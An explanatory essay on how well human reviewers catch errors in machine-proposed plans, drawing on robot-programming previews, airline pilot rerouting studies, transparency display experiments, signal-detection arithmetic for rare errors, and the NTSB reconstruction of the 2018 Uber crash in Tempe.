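The gap between simulated and real motion is sometimes small enough to ignore. In *Toward Holistic Planning and Control Optimization for Dual-Arm Rearrangement* (2024), two real arms followed their planned paths with errors that the researchers considered acceptable, and the researchers concluded that they could plan in simulation with confidence. The arms were moving objects around, which usually tolerates larger errors than welding.

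### What isn't in the model

The drawings in a simulation have to match the real parts and tools, and some things are difficult to draw. *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) notes that flexible pipes are hard to show in a simulation but significantly restrict a robot's movements. A hose that hangs clear of the arm in one position may catch on a clamp in another. Grippers also bend when they pick up something heavy, so a part may hang lower than it does on the screen.

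A program check accounts only for obstacles that somebody has entered. *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (2021) describes an interface in which users place a red virtual box around each real object that the robot must avoid. A toolbox left in the cell afterwards would have no box around it, and neither would a person who walks in, so cells also need devices such as interlocked gates or light curtains that stop the robot regardless of its program.

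Timing can differ too, particularly if the simulator and the real controller round off corners or accelerate differently. For one robot working alone, that changes little except the cycle time. But if two robots share a space and the first leaves it 0.2 seconds later than in the simulation, a second robot moving at 1 metre per second will by then be 20 cm farther along than planned. Real robots also don't repeat their timing perfectly. Ikeda and Szafir, in *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists*, note that two runs of the same program can differ because of communication delays or faulty hardware.

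### Can people spot a bad path?

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) gives fuller results from the experiment in which 32 people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements, half of which led to a collision, in three set-ups. In two of them, people used a headset or a monitor to study a trail of future arm positions while the robot stood still. In the third, the arm moved and they pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

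| Set-up | Correct | Mistakes in 14 | d′ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 3.4 | 1.79 | 12 seconds |
| Monitor | 66% | 4.8 | 0.94 | 19 seconds |
| Watching the arm, with a stop button | 60% | 5.6 | 0.79 | Not comparable |

The measure d′ rises with the catch rate and falls with the false rejection rate, so people can't raise it just by answering "collision" more often. It nearly doubled from the monitor to the headset, so the headset helped people tell bad plans from good ones. The headset saved 38% of the time. An earlier version of the paper reported 62%, which may have been the share of time that remained, since 12 seconds is about 62% of 19.

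The monitor preview, which is closest to what MoveIt's users see, was not significantly better than watching the arm and pressing a stop button. Many participants found it cumbersome to move the virtual viewpoint with a mouse. However, participants always used the stop button first, so they had more practice by the time they used the monitor.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four. They were novices, and Rosen and colleagues had arranged the blocks so that some hid others. But a factory would also have far fewer bad plans than this experiment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans lead to a collision, and a reviewer misjudges 24% of the bad plans and 24% of the sound ones. The reviewer would catch about 8 bad plans and reject about 238 sound ones, or roughly 30 needless rejections for each collision prevented.

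Software with an accurate model of the blocks would have found all seven collisions in the experiment. People are more useful for finding objects missing from the model, which a headset wearer can see on the real table. But Rosen and colleagues noticed that the headset's overlay drifted by several centimetres over long use. That is far more than the positioning errors of the industrial arms above, and enough to hide a real collision or suggest a false one.

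The form of the preview also matters. Rosen and colleagues first tried an animation, but people had to watch it several times. A line showing only the tool's path would have left out the elbow, which can also hit things. They settled on a sparse trail of arms that darkened towards the end of the movement. In a pilot with six people, *ReachVox* (2025) found that a trail of semi-transparent arms helped users see how much space a robot would take up but hid important parts of the scene.

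Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning*, had 18 people check a robot's learned behaviour for errors before it acted. They see an advantage in showing the simulated robot in its real surroundings, because nobody then has to model the whole environment. Ikeda and Szafir asked 24 roboticists to program a small wheeled robot using RViz, a flat map or a headset. Their evidence is the roboticists' comments rather than counts of faults found. The comments suggest that clutter is a problem, and Ikeda and Szafir recommend showing only what matters for the current task.

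### What the slow run adds

A slow run of the real arm in the real cell gives the engineer evidence that a display computed from the drawings cannot, because it includes the actual obstacles, such as a hose or a clamp bolted on in the wrong place. It also relies less on the engineer's judgement. In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, people who watched an arm often failed to predict whether it would hit something, but in a slow run the collision itself reveals the fault.

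Low speed makes such a collision much less harmful. A tool moving at 250 mm per second has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 metres per second. If the engineer takes half a second to release the switch, the tool travels about 12 cm before it begins to stop, compared with a metre at the higher speed. The tool can still hit a part 5 cm away before she reacts, so she has to watch closely when the arm approaches anything.

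Some faults appear only at full speed. A hose swings wider, a gripper may lose hold of a heavy part, and the joint errors that Bauer and colleagues measured change with speed, load and temperature. A program checked on a cold robot may run slightly differently once the robot warms up. When robots that share a space all run slowly, they may also meet at different moments than they would at full speed. The effects of speed are a reason for the standard's manual high-speed mode, though that mode gives the person less time to react.

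The slow run also takes the cell out of production and needs a trained person beside the robot. A 10-metre path that takes 5 seconds at 2 metres per second takes 40 seconds at the reduced speed. If a full check takes ten minutes and the program then makes 10,000 parts, the check adds 0.06 seconds per part.

### When every part needs a new path

A robot that picks loose parts out of a bin can't use one checked program, because each part lies differently and software has to plan a new path for it. According to *KiloBot*, the main limitation of offline programming is that it can't adapt when the robot has to find objects with its own sensors.

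If each path is 4 metres long, it takes 2 seconds at 2 metres per second and 16 seconds at the reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second. Checking the paths for 1,000 parts would take about four and a half hours. The check would also achieve little, because by the end of the slow run the robot has already picked up the part and will not use that path again.

Engineers can still test a sample of paths. If 300 test paths all run without a collision, engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such paths cause one. A rate just under 1% would mean about ten collisions in a shift of 1,000 parts. The result doesn't apply to a different kind of part or a bin in a new position.

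A preview can also appear while the robot is working. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a headset display for an arm controlled by a trained model. The display shows the next few positions of the two gripper tips as blue and red lines, which darken towards the later positions. This lets an operator step in early, but somebody must watch every movement, which gives up much of the benefit of automation.

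*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model, instead of a person, reviews the preview. The software draws the planned gripper paths on the camera image and reports how long each part of the movement will take. The model reviews this preview by default but can skip it to save a call. Once the model accepts a plan, the robot follows that exact path without replanning, which avoids the mismatch between preview and movement that a random planner can cause. The simulation pauses while the model reviews the plan, but a factory conveyor belt would keep moving.

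Auriga also compares the arm's measured position with the preview during the movement. In free space the two match closely, so a deviation almost always means that the arm has touched something. The comparison can detect an obstacle missing from the model only after the arm touches it, so it works best at speeds where a touch does little damage.

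## Do people catch errors in plans that a machine proposes?

In experiments, people who have to judge a machine's plan from a screen catch some bad plans and miss others. The share they catch depends heavily on what the display shows and on whether they had to work on the plan themselves. Pilots accepting a new flight path and remote agents approving a taxi's route have to judge plans this way, while an engineer who doubts a robot program can run it slowly and see whether the arm hits anything.

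### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours flying commercial aircraft, to reroute simulated flights around storms. They all used a program that drew routes over a weather map and calculated fuel and arrival times, but it gave some pilots more help than others.

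Ten pilots had to build each route themselves by clicking on its navigation points. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits. For the last ten, the program proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. These pilots could accept the proposal, keep the original route or make their own.

The third of the four cases tested whether pilots would catch a poor proposal. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some too high to fly over, and the program automatically proposed a route between two severe storm cells. Summer storms in Texas can grow and merge quickly, but the program treated the forecast as certain, so the gap looked safe. Layton and colleagues considered this eastern route poor and a route farther west more reasonable. The numbers in the table are pilots out of ten.

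| | Made their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a proposal automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the program's route, close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took a slower route into headwinds | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is weak evidence that proposals mislead people, because each group had only ten pilots. If the kind of help made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one pilot against four in that direction would still occur about 15% of the time.

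The first case is much stronger evidence that a proposal changes what people choose. Most of the pilots who made their own routes kept farther from the storm, a difference that chance would produce in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments. Layton and colleagues judged all the chosen routes reasonable, so no pilot made an error.

Case 1 also shows how a proposal can change what people look at. Pilots who built their own routes had to decide, at one navigation point, whether to turn towards the destination or stay clear of the storm a little longer. They zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg ran to the forecast storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots with more help, 18 looked at the whole route on the national map and thought it seemed fine. People making a plan are led to look at the places where it might fail, while people checking a finished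 plan have to think of looking there. Layton and colleagues had not foreseen this difference, so they too had overlooked what the uncertain forecast meant for their test case.

### Checking a plan and still accepting it

The pilots who took the poor route in Case 3 did put effort into planning. Nine of the ten who received automatic proposals worked out at least two kinds of route in detail, compared with five of those who made their own routes and three of those who could ask for proposals.

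Several of the pilots drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes during the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They noticed no other option, so they went back to the program's proposal. They had ruled out the western route because of a single fault, without comparing the overall risks of the two routes. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

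Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. These pilots checked, so they were not complacent, and their behaviour is closer to automation bias. A record of how long each pilot spent or how many screens he opened would have made the review look thorough.

Pilots who planned their own routes sometimes chose poor ones. The self-planner who flew east chose one leg at a time, always moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared east with west. Another avoided the whole storm system with a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. In Case 2, four of the ten self-planners went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three self-planners had not looked at the wind map. All ten pilots with automatic proposals took the faster route north.

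The proposals helped in an ordinary case and may have hurt in an unusual one. If we take the small samples at face value, proposals prevented four slower routes in ten in Case 2 and added three poor ones in ten in Case 3. If ordinary cases were 100 times as common, proposals would do more harm than good only if flying between the storm cells was more than about 130 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late. That could well be true, because flying between the cells might damage the aircraft.

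*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes programs like this one as brittle because they can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. It notes that the usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop". The third case shows why this safeguard is hard to rely on. The program's mistake and the pilot's acceptance of it can have the same cause, which in this case was taking the forecast too literally.

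### When approval is compulsory

People can miss errors in a machine's plan even when they must approve every action. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent clearances, which are instructions or permissions to change height, speed or route. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automatic systems act. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the action.

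An earlier paper from the same research, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a flight rule or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an undesirable way.

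Pilots were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. An invented example shows why. Suppose a pilot approves a new speed, and the flight computer also deletes a height limit later in the descent. If she checks only that the aircraft will do what she asked, she will miss the deletion, which she had no reason to expect. Similarly, a remote agent who approves a taxi's path round a parked van could confirm that the path clears the van without noticing that it also crosses a bus lane.

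Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. The drivers who hit the balloon car on Volvo's test track had also wrongly predicted what their car would do, although nobody had asked them to approve anything.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral thesis on the same problem, found that high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor error detection, and so was low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because a pilot who assumes that a clearance is sound has little reason to examine it. The second contradicts the common idea that distrust makes people careful. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation also understand it less well, and so have weaker expectations to compare its actions with.

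Requiring a supervisor's consent before the machine acts helps when she is absent, but not when she approves a plan without noticing its fault. The faulty plan then goes ahead, as it would if the machine acted unless she objected.

Stepping in only for exceptions also creates a timing problem. Dekker and Woods briefed air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would intervene only for exceptions. Their article, *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, describes the dilemma this creates for controllers. If two aircraft look likely to come too close in ten minutes, a controller who steps in now may be correcting something the pilots were about to sort out, which counts as a false rejection. If she waits until she is sure, she has less time and less airspace to work with.

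Olson and Sarter studied only the consent rule. A direct test of the two rules would give comparable groups of people the same plans under each rule and count how many bad plans and how many sound plans they stopped.

### The three levels of transparency

If people miss errors because they can't predict what a machine will do or why, a display could tell them more. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based transparency model, which lists what a display should reveal about a machine's plan to help a person perceive what is around her, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. These three steps come from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. The taxi example in the table is invented.

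| Level | What the display answers | A taxi at roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the machine trying to do? | Move into the left lane |
| 2 | Why? | Cones close the right lane |
| 3 | What should happen, and how certain is it? | Back in lane after 60 metres, 80% likely |

Most of the previews described so far, such as the line on a Tesla's screen, are at Level 1. Level 2 gives the supervisor a claim she can check against the camera picture, such as which lane the cones close. Level 3 adds the software's uncertainty, but the flight-planning program in Layton and colleagues' study did not account for uncertainty in forecasts, so a Level 3 display would have had none to show.

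Researchers at the US Army's laboratory used the model to design displays for soldiers working with a ground robot and for people managing a team of unmanned vehicles. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that as transparency increased, the joint performance of person and machine improved and people's trust better matched the machine's abilities. Joint performance can improve because people accept more good advice, reject more bad advice, or both, so the improvement alone does not show that people caught more errors.

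In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues had participants direct several unmanned vehicles. For every mission, the software recommended two plans and marked one as its first choice. Each participant worked at all three levels of transparency. Offering two plans gives operators something to compare, though an operator in a hurry can still take the first choice every time. The pilots in Case 3 had to come up with an alternative themselves.

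### Giving reasons for a detour

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, recorded separately whether people accepted good advice and bad advice. They ran two experiments, each with 60 people, about 21 years old on average, recruited through a Florida university. Each participant led a simulated convoy of three vehicles along a planned route. When something on the map threatened the route, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected.

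RoboLeader made 18 recommendations to each person, and six of them were wrong. To catch the errors, participants had to use messages from a commander, some of which reported that a danger on the map had cleared and the original route was safe. The messages were independent evidence, much like a call from the police to a robotaxi company. Participants also had to watch camera images for threats, ignore messages meant for other units and answer questions about the scene.

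One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six. In the first experiment, participants had no information about conditions on the detour. In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons included how it had weighed them. The percentages are based on the average number of errors in each group.

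| What RoboLeader showed | First experiment: catch rate | First experiment: false rejection rate | Second experiment: catch rate | Second experiment: false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 46% | 7% | 83% | 31% |
| With the reason | 81% | 9% | 85% | 32% |
| With the reason and its age | 56% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation accepted more than half of the bad detours, and six of the 20 accepted every one. When people also saw the reason, they caught 81% of the bad detours and wrongly rejected good recommendations about as often as before. Decisions took about 7.5 seconds either way. This is the best evidence here that a more informative preview can help people catch errors. The reason probably helped because it named the danger that RoboLeader was avoiding, so participants could connect that danger with a message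 saying it had gone.

Adding the age of the information removed most of this gain. Wright and colleagues think that the extra detail was ambiguous and encouraged people to go along with the program. A six-hour-old report of an ambush might mean that the attackers have left, or only that nobody has looked since. The participants had no rule for deciding which, and a supervisor who can't interpret a detail may well defer to the machine. Designers who follow the transparency model should therefore ask what a reviewer could do with each item before adding it.

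The participants' ratings would have misled a designer about which display best helped people catch errors. In the first experiment, the group that caught the most bad detours gave RoboLeader the lowest combined rating for usability and trust. The group that also saw the age of the information rated it higher but caught far fewer bad detours.

### More information and more refusals

In the second experiment, explanations made almost no difference. People who saw events on both routes already caught 83% of the bad detours without an explanation. They also rejected 31% of the good ones, more than four times the share in the first experiment.

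Seeing more of the scene seems to have made people more willing to reject detours without making them better at telling good detours from bad ones. Without reasons, the catch rate rose from 46% in the first experiment to 83% in the second, but overall accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Estimated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell good detours from bad ones, went from about 1.4 to 1.5 without reasons and from about 2.2 to 1.5 with them. These estimates are rough because different people took part in the two experiments and averages hide individual differences.

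With the experiment's mix of good and bad advice, the second display prevented about nine bad detours for every 12 extra refusals of good ones. That makes it the better display if accepting a bad detour is more than 1.3 times as bad as refusing a good one, which is very likely in a war zone.

In the second experiment, participants with a smaller working memory accepted more bad detours, but working memory explained only about 8% of the variation. Scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, meant to measure a tendency to complacency, explained about 14% of the variation in correct decisions. Both seem to play a part, but most of the differences between people had other causes.

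Advice can also fail because experts reject it too often. In *Strategic Conformance*, a thesis on air traffic control, Westin (2017) argues that controllers may distrust a system because they can't see its reasoning or because that reasoning differs from their own. The project behind the thesis proposed that controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their preferred way of solving conflicts. This could reduce rejections of good advice, but it might also weaken the controller's check on the plan, because she is less likely to question a plan in her own style, even when that style is wrong for the situation.

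### Time, workload, practice and effort

Time pressure clearly hurt the performance of Olson and Sarter's pilots. Wright and colleagues' participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so they had unlimited time to reach their 81% catch rate. Remote taxi staff get no such pause, because traffic keeps moving and their employers time them.

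The RoboLeader experiments can't show how many errors the side tasks caused, because everyone had the same ones. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research that found complacency mainly when people had to divide their attention, and found that high workload, inexperience and long periods of reliable service all encouraged excessive trust. People who saw reasons did not report significantly more workload than those who did not in either experiment, though they took somewhat longer to decide in the second.

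Giving the machine more of the job doesn't reliably help people supervise it better. Wright and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the RoboLeader program reduced workload but did not always improve people's performance or their awareness of the situation. In some cases performance fell when the program had the most autonomy. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation helped operators notice what was happening but not understand it. An operator who only notices what is happening can catch a path that runs through a cone, but needs to understand the situation to catch a path that avoids the cone for a bad reason.

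Practice could raise or lower the share of errors people catch. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' experience and their performance, though 30 pilots are too few to rule out a modest one. Someone who reviews plans for a year might learn where the software tends to fail, which nobody can learn in a three-hour session. But seeing the software succeed thousands of times also teaches that person to expect success.

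How much effort checking takes seems to matter more than how diligent a person is. In Case 1 of the flight-planning study, all ten people who planned their own routes displayed the detailed map of air routes because they couldn't work without it. Only five of the ten pilots with automatic proposals did so. These pilots could accept a proposal with one decision, but had to go through several screens to look for a reason to refuse it. When Wright and colleagues put the reason for the detour on the screen, checking became easier, accepting became no harder, and people caught errors more often.

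### Do proposals invite agreement?

People who favour previews and people who distrust them often compare them with different alternatives. If the machine would otherwise act without warning, a preview can only add chances to catch an error. Participants in the first RoboLeader experiment caught 46% of bad detours even with the most basic display, and without one they would have caught none before the convoy turned.

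The critics usually compare reviewing a finished plan with making the plan oneself. Reviewers consider fewer alternatives and think less about what could go wrong, as Case 1 shows. This comparison applies to flight planners and to Mars rover drivers, who used to lay out every route by hand. It applies much less to taxi passengers and warehouse workers, who would never have planned the machine's path.

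A fair criticism is that companies may count the reviewer as a second planner. If the software plans badly in one case in 100 and an independent planner would make the same mistake in one case in 20, both would be wrong in one case in 2,000. A reviewer who accepts 40% of the bad proposals lets through a bad plan in one case in 250, which is two and a half times better than no review but eight times worse than the company might claim. The 40% comes from four pilots out of ten, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

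The RoboLeader results also indicate that how often people accept a machine's proposals depends partly on the display. Similar participants doing the same task accepted 54% of bad detours with one display and 19% with another. A designer who measures only trust or accuracy won't know whether a display leads people to accept bad proposals.

### When bad plans are rare

Experimenters make errors common because they would otherwise need thousands of trials. A third of RoboLeader's recommendations were wrong, one of the four flight-planning cases had a poor proposal, all of Olson and Sarter's descents had a conflict, and half of the robot movements in Rosen and colleagues' headset experiment ended in a collision. By contrast, a remote agent might see an unsafe plan twice in 1,000 requests.

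At that frequency, needless refusals would far outnumber unsafe plans caught, as with the robot-arm judgements. A reviewer who matched the best group in the first RoboLeader experiment would stop about 1.6 of the two unsafe plans and refuse about 90 sound ones. A taxi company would not tolerate this for long, and the agents would learn to refuse fewer plans.

Statistics gives a precise version of this pressure. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible should reject a plan only if what she sees is at least this many times more likely with an unsafe plan than with a sound one:

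threshold = (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of refusing a sound plan ÷ cost of approving an unsafe one)

Suppose approving an unsafe plan is as bad as rejecting a safe one. In the RoboLeader experiments, a reviewer should then have rejected a plan only if what she saw was more than 2 times as likely with an unsafe plan as with a safe one. When two plans in 1,000 are unsafe, that threshold is 499, so she should approve plans that look quite suspicious.

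The bell-curve model behind d′ can be used to estimate how the share of bad plans affects the catch rate. When a third of the plans are bad, the model predicts that a reviewer with a d′ of 2.2, like the group that saw reasons, will catch about 78% of the bad plans and wrongly reject about 8% of the good ones, close to what the participants did. When two in 1,000 are bad, the same reviewer, with no loss of skill or effort, would catch only about 4% because she would approve nearly everything. She would be right to do so if missing a bad plan and rejecting a good one are equally bad.

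Approving an unsafe plan is worse than refusing a safe one when people could be hurt. To keep the laboratory's threshold when only two plans in 1,000 are unsafe, a reviewer would have to treat an unsafe approval as about 250 times as bad as a needless refusal. That ratio seems reasonable, or even too low, for a path through a school crossing. But an agent who refuses a plan immediately faces a longer call and a blocked street, while most of the unsafe plans she approves will end without a crash and without anyone telling her they were unsafe.

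The model is based on the optimistic assumption that she keeps looking as carefully as before. The Volvo drivers who crashed while watching the obstacle had met a single failure after a long, nearly faultless drive. That is closer to ordinary supervision than any experiment in which a third of the plans are bad. Wright and colleagues dismissed five people who fell asleep during their sessions, which is normal practice but removed some of the behaviour that long, uneventful work produces.

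Real catch rates might be higher than the laboratory's because professional staff know the job better than students do and because some unsafe plans are blatant, such as a path into a river. The d′ of 2.2 describes the errors that Wright and colleagues wrote, and catching those depended on remembering a message. For an error that anyone would spot at a glance, d′ might be 5. The same model then gives a catch rate of about 90%, even if only two in 1,000 plans contain an error and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The catch rate in service therefore depends largely on how many of the software's mistakes look wrong to the person checking the plan.

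## Which errors can a preview not show?

Some software errors can't be seen on a preview, however carefully someone examines it. If a car's software mistakes a flooded dip for dry road, for example, it draws the same line through the dip as it would if the road were dry. A reviewer who sees only that line can't tell that the plan should be rejected.

### The argument in steps

The dip is one case of a general argument:

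1. The software computes the preview from its world model.
2. If two real situations produce the same model state, they therefore produce the same preview.
3. A reviewer who sees only the preview, and knows nothing else that differs between the two situations, has to judge them alike.
4. If the plan is safe in one situation and deadly in the other, she is wrong about one of them.

Randomness doesn't help the viewer tell the safe situation from the deadly one. If the planner makes random choices, each preview is still equally likely in both situations. If the viewer rejects one plan in ten at random, she rejects the deadly plan no more often than the safe one.

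A sceptic could reply that a modern car's model contains thousands of numbers, so two real situations almost never produce exactly the same state. This is true, but a reviewer can't tell two drawings apart if they differ by a few pixels. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing can reveal about another, has a version of the argument that doesn't need identical states. Let W be the real situation, M the model state and V the preview. The mutual information I(W; V) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing V reduces uncertainty about W. The software computes V from M alone, so a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

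I(W; V) ≤ I(W; M)

A preview can't contain more information about the world than the model it is drawn from. Suppose a dip in the road floods on one night in ten, and the model detects six of every ten floods and never reports water on a dry road. Before seeing the preview, a reviewer has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the dip is flooded. Knowing the model's full state would remove 0.23 bits, about half, so even the most detailed preview can't remove more. If the preview shows a dry dip, the chance of a flood falls only from 10% to about 4%.

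A preview can easily leave out information the software has. If the software detects water but draws only the planned path, and would draw the same path through a dry dip, the reviewer can't tell from the preview that the dip is flooded.

The inequality doesn't limit how well people use the information they get. If the screen shows the planned path running through water, a reviewer can object even though the software flagged no problem, because she may be able to predict what a metre of water will do to a car better than the planner can.

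### Two ways out

Step 3 assumes that the reviewer has only the preview, so the conclusion need not hold if she has independent evidence, such as live video beneath the line the software draws. The video helps only if it shows her something the drawing doesn't. If the water is as hard to see on the video as it was for the software to detect, she gains very little from it.

Background knowledge can also make the picture look implausible. Take the same software, which misses four floods in ten. If the dip floods on one night in 1,000, there is a 0.04% chance that a dip drawn as dry is flooded. If there is a storm warning and the dip floods on half of such nights, the chance is 29%. A reviewer who knows the weather should approve the drawing on an ordinary night and reject an identical one when there is a storm warning.

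Sometimes a preview looks odd enough to reveal an error. A reviewer might see a "parked car" that is a metre farther to the right each time she looks. But background knowledge can expose an error only if the error makes the preview look unusual. If the software misses a pedestrian, the screen shows an empty road, as it does most of the time.

### Which errors are visible

| Error | Example | Can the reviewer see it on the preview? |
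|---|---|---|
| Bad plan, correct model | The line runs through a cone on the screen | Yes |
| Missing object | The software hasn't detected a worker behind the cones | No |
| Wrong label | The software takes a pedestrian for a parked car | Only if the label or the object's behaviour looks odd |
| Wrong physics | Simulated sand holds the wheels, but real sand doesn't | Only if she knows the ground |
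| A rule or condition the model has no place for | Police are holding traffic back | Only if she knows the rule |
| Change after the preview | A cyclist enters the route after approval | No |
| Movement that differs from the one shown | The planner computes a new path after approval | No |

A bad plan based on a correct model is the easiest error to catch on a preview. Software can catch many of these errors on its own by comparing the path with every object in its model before proposing it, as robot programming tools do. The bad plans that remain are more likely to involve judgement, such as passing a stopped ambulance too closely.

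A reviewer has to search the whole scene to find an object the machine missed, because nothing on the screen marks it. If the object is only mislabelled, it still appears on the screen, so she has a reason to look at that spot on the camera picture.

Errors in a model's physics are hard to spot in a preview because the picture can still be accurate. When Spirit's wheels broke through the crust on Mars, the terrain model had the shape of the ground right. Similarly, the software might detect every vehicle and person correctly but have no way to represent a rule that nobody may pass.

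Unlike the others, the errors in the last two rows can occur even if the model is correct when the reviewer looks, so a camera picture at that moment wouldn't reveal them either. To catch them, someone or something has to check again after the approval, as Waymo's software does with its agents' suggestions and Auriga does with a robot arm's movements.

A single failure can combine several of these errors. If a car mistakes a flagger (a road worker who directs traffic) for a signpost, it mislabels a person and therefore also misses the flagger's instructions.

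### A perfect reviewer can still miss eight in twenty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine proposes 20 unsafe plans, and the preview shows the error in 12 of them but not in the other 8. A perfect reviewer who sees only previews catches those 12, or 60%. An ordinary reviewer who also has a raw camera view might catch three quarters of the errors visible on the preview, which is 9, and half of the rest, which is 4. She catches 13 of the 20, or 65%, which is more than the perfect reviewer catches.

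The 60% limit assumes that the perfect reviewer never rejects a sound plan. She could catch more by rejecting plans that look fine, but if the hidden errors look exactly like sound plans, she has to reject both at the same rate. If v is the share of unsafe plans that are visibly unsafe and f is her false rejection rate, her catch rate is at most

v + (1 − v) × f.

If a preview shows 60% of errors and the viewer rejects 3% of sound plans, she can catch at most about 61% of errors. To catch 80%, she would have to reject half of all sound plans.

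The limit also depends on how well the software catches its own mistakes. As developers add automatic checks, they mainly remove errors that are visible in the model, so the share of remaining errors that a reviewer can see is likely to fall. In the table, the ordinary reviewer's skill stays the same as the mix of errors changes.

| Share of unsafe plans visible on the preview | Perfect reviewer, preview only | Ordinary reviewer, preview and camera |
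|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% |

The camera's advantage depends on the assumption that she catches half of the hidden errors. In the first row, she needs to catch at least 3 of the 8 to match the perfect reviewer. People can misread a scene even with video of it, as an agent in Michigan did when telling a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

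Tests can also overstate how many errors reviewers catch. If a company plants only errors that are visible on the screen, the ordinary reviewer in the example scores 75%, but without the camera she would catch only 45% of the full mix. The company would probably never discover the difference, because it would not be counting the errors that the test left out.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

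On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driving seat to supervise it. The NTSB's accident report reconstructs the software's estimates of its surroundings during the last seconds before the crash. The third column below is an inference about what a preview based on those estimates would have looked like.

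| Seconds before impact | Software's label and prediction | What a preview would have drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, no predicted path | A car off to the left and a clear lane ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | An object off to the left and a clear lane ahead |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown, either still or travelling along the next lane | A flickering shape and a clear lane ahead |
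| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | A bicycle to the left and a clear lane ahead |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, not moving, partly in the SUV's lane | A path bending round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the SUV's lane | A collision |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, treated her as a new object, and often predicted that she would stay still.

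Until 1.5 seconds before the crash, a reviewer looking at the plan at any single moment would have seen a path with nothing in it. The plan at 1.5 seconds would also have looked sensible, because it steered around an object that the software treated as stationary. But the woman was walking from left to right, and the path bent to the right, into the space she was about to enter.

Someone who watched the drawing for several seconds might have noticed that something was wrong. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian would have moved about five metres between the first "not moving" prediction and the last. A stationary object can't do that, and real objects don't turn from cars into bicycles. But to spot these errors from background knowledge, the supervisor would have had to study the screen for several seconds in a car travelling at about 44 mph, and she would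 have learned more by looking at the road.

Uber's tablet showed the route and the car's movement. The supervisor told investigators that she had been paying attention to it just before the crash. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme, and video shows her looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. A better preview would not have helped someone who wasn't looking at the road or the plan.

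The software eventually recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, but it gave the supervisor no alert for the next second, while it suppressed braking to check the hazard. Uber had designed this delay because it feared false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. An immediate alert might have reduced the impact speed, but it probably would not have prevented the collision. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 23 metres away and needed about 21 metres to stop under hard braking, so the supervisor would have had about a tenth of a second to react.

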